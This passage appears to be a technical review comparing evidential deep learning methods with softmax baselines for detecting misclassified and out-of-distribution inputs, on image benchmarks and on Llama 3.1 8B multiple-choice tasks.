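The strongest results in Sensoy and colleagues' 2018 paper were on unfamiliar images. They rotated a handwritten 1 through 180 degrees. A softmax network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between about 110 and 130, with high probability each time. The evidential network's class probabilities all fell and its uncertainty estimate rose once the rotation passed about 50 degrees. On images from outside the training classes, the entropy of the evidential network's predictions was much closer to the maximum than that of the alternatives.

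A detector needs low entropy on familiar images as well as high entropy on unfamiliar ones, but the KL regulariser raises entropy on both. Suppose one network has an entropy of about 1.5 on unfamiliar images and 1.2 on familiar ones, while another has 0.8 and 0.05. The first looks better in a plot of unfamiliar images alone, but the second is probably easier to use, because a threshold between its two groups would misclassify fewer images. Measures such as AUROC take both groups into account.

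The AUROC comparison by Shen and colleagues, in which distillation scored highest, is the most thorough test of evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar or altered images. These images were house numbers, clothing, Tiny-ImageNet photographs, and corrupted versions of the familiar images. The comparison did not include a plain cross-entropy network, with or without a temperature, so it does not show whether any evidential method detects unfamiliar images better than the top softmax probability does.

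Chun and colleagues do include cross-entropy. Their own method, ETN, adds an evidential output to a finished network without retraining it:

1. A small add-on network reads the finished network's last internal features and outputs a distribution over a positive number $A$, which differs from input to input.
2. The Dirichlet parameters are $\text{softplus}(A z_k) + b_k$, where $z_k$ are the original logits and $b_k$ are learned constants.
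3. Training pulls this Dirichlet towards a very concentrated one on the correct class, with a penalty that keeps $A$ close to a chosen range.
4. At test time, the method averages the predictions from about ten draws of $A$.

For logits of (2, 0, −1) and constants of 0.1, $A = 1$ gives Dir(2.2, 0.8, 0.4), with a top probability of 0.65, and $A = 5$ gives Dir(10.1, 0.8, 0.1), with a top probability of 0.92. $A$ therefore changes both the mean and the total concentration. It acts like a temperature that the network sets for each input, so it can reorder inputs far more than a single shared temperature can.

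On CIFAR-10, with the top mean probability as the score, the AUPR figures were:

| Method | Right from wrong answers | CIFAR-10 from house numbers | CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training with cross-entropy | 97.7 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| Extra training with evidential loss | 97.9 | 75.9 | 83.8 |
| Ensemble | 98.9 | 83.7 | 85.8 |
| ETN | 99.0 | 85.2 | 86.7 |

The first two rows differ only in the loss. The evidential loss was 4.7 points better at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a gap larger than the variation between runs. The 2.6-point gap on house numbers is smaller than that variation. This is some evidence that an evidential loss can improve detection of unfamiliar images even when it slightly lowers accuracy.

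ETN's lead over the first row is harder to attribute to evidential modelling, because the extra training had already lowered the cross-entropy network's accuracy by almost three points, and by more than 30 on ImageNet. A user who wanted a softmax baseline would keep the original network, which the table doesn't include.

Chun and colleagues tested ETN on ImageNet against a version that replaces its input-dependent number with one fixed number for all images, as in temperature scaling. The fixed number was slightly better than ETN at separating right answers from wrong ones by top probability. ETN was better by about 17% when the score was the total concentration, and by 21.5% at detecting unfamiliar images when the score was mutual information. So ETN's gain in spotting mistakes disappears against a well-scaled softmax output. Its remaining advantage is a better ranking by total concentration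 and mutual information, which both depend on a concentration that cross-entropy does not train.

Those scores were not the most useful ones anyway. ETN provides both the top mean probability and the mutual information, so the two can be compared within the same network:

| Unfamiliar images | Top mean probability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (network trained on CIFAR-10) | 85.2 | 85.2 |
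| CIFAR-100 (network trained on CIFAR-10) | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 95.8 | 94.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 74.9 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | 83.7 | 79.4 |

Mutual information never beat the top probability at detecting unfamiliar inputs here, although it is the measure of epistemic uncertainty and should be best at this task. On the ImageNet variants it was worse by 2 to 7 points. These variants contain the same classes as ImageNet in unusual forms, so they test for a change of style rather than new kinds of object.

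Pandey and colleagues report a large gain in a harder setting, where a pretrained network learns all 100 CIFAR-100 classes from five images each. With a KL weight of 1, the added term that restores learning raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.633 to 0.882. The detection score was one minus the top mean probability, so it used the mean prediction and not the spread. The term also raised accuracy from about 49% to 77%, and much of the improvement in detection may come from the network being more confident about its own classes because it recognises more of them. The comparison shows that the term repairs a failure of evidential training, but it doesn't show an advantage over a softmax network, which doesn't have that failure.

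### Language models

To apply these losses to a language model, Chun and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions and kept only the tokens A, B, C and D as classes. They first fine-tuned the model on each test's training questions with ordinary cross-entropy, then adapted it on the smaller validation set with each method. They used MMLU questions on mathematics, computer science and health as unfamiliar inputs.

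One of the baselines was IB-EDL, an evidential method from 2025 designed for language models. It adds a penalty meant to stop the evidence from growing too large. The penalty is based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a model's internal representation should keep only the information about the input that it needs for the answer. The table gives AUPR with the top mean probability as the score.

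| Method | RACE, right from wrong | RACE from MMLU | OpenBookQA, right from wrong | OpenBookQA from MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.1 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 89.8 |
| Evidential loss | 91.7 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 79.9 |
| IB-EDL | 96.2 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 |
| Dropout at test time | 96.9 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 89.0 |
| ETN | 97.6 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 91.7 |

Ordinary cross-entropy beat the plain evidential loss by 5 to 11 points on every measure, the opposite of the result on CIFAR-10. IB-EDL closed most of that gap but didn't overtake cross-entropy. Its accuracy was also lower, at 86.0% on RACE and 81.6% on OpenBookQA, compared with 89.5% and 87.1% for cross-entropy. Chun and colleagues applied IB-EDL to a small validation set after ordinary fine-tuning, so these figures may understate how it performs as the main training loss.

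ETN beat cross-entropy by 0.2 to 1.9 points. The largest gain, on OpenBookQA against MMLU, is about twice the standard deviation of the cross-entropy result. As with the images, the top probability was a better score than total concentration or mutual information. On OpenBookQA, for example, the AUPR for separating right answers from wrong ones was 97.2 with the top probability and 94.6 with total concentration.

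Restricting the classes to four letters makes the comparison clean but hides part of the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.03, B 0.01, and C and D 0.005 each, with the other 0.95 spread over tokens that aren't answers. After the restriction, A has a probability of 0.6. The model looks moderately confident, though it originally gave the four letters a total probability of only 0.05.

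Treating the whole vocabulary as classes raises other problems, because a model like Llama 3.1 has more than 100,000 tokens. If each token's Dirichlet parameter starts at one, as in the original method, then with 100,000 tokens, evidence of 10,000 for one token gives it a probability of only 0.09. Methods that learn or tune the starting value, as ETN does, can avoid this, but the experiments with four letters don't test them at that scale.

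Ordinary text also provides less suitable training labels than multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, but many different words could come next in a passage, and the training text contains only one of them. A KL regulariser that penalises evidence for every other token would treat good alternatives as mistakes, as it does with other plausible labels for an ambiguous photograph.

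For long answers, users care about how certain the model is of the answer's content, rather than the probability of a class. A model can be sure of its answer but unsure which word to write next. For example, "Paris" and "the French capital" may answer a question equally well but begin with different tokens, and a per-token Dirichlet would record this as uncertainty. A 200-word answer may also contain one invented date, and averaging the vacuity over all tokens would hide the model's doubt about the date, because the model predicts the grammatical words around it easily. Using an evidential loss here would require defining which answers count as the same and how to combine the uncertainty of an answer's parts, and experiments with four answer letters don't test either choice.
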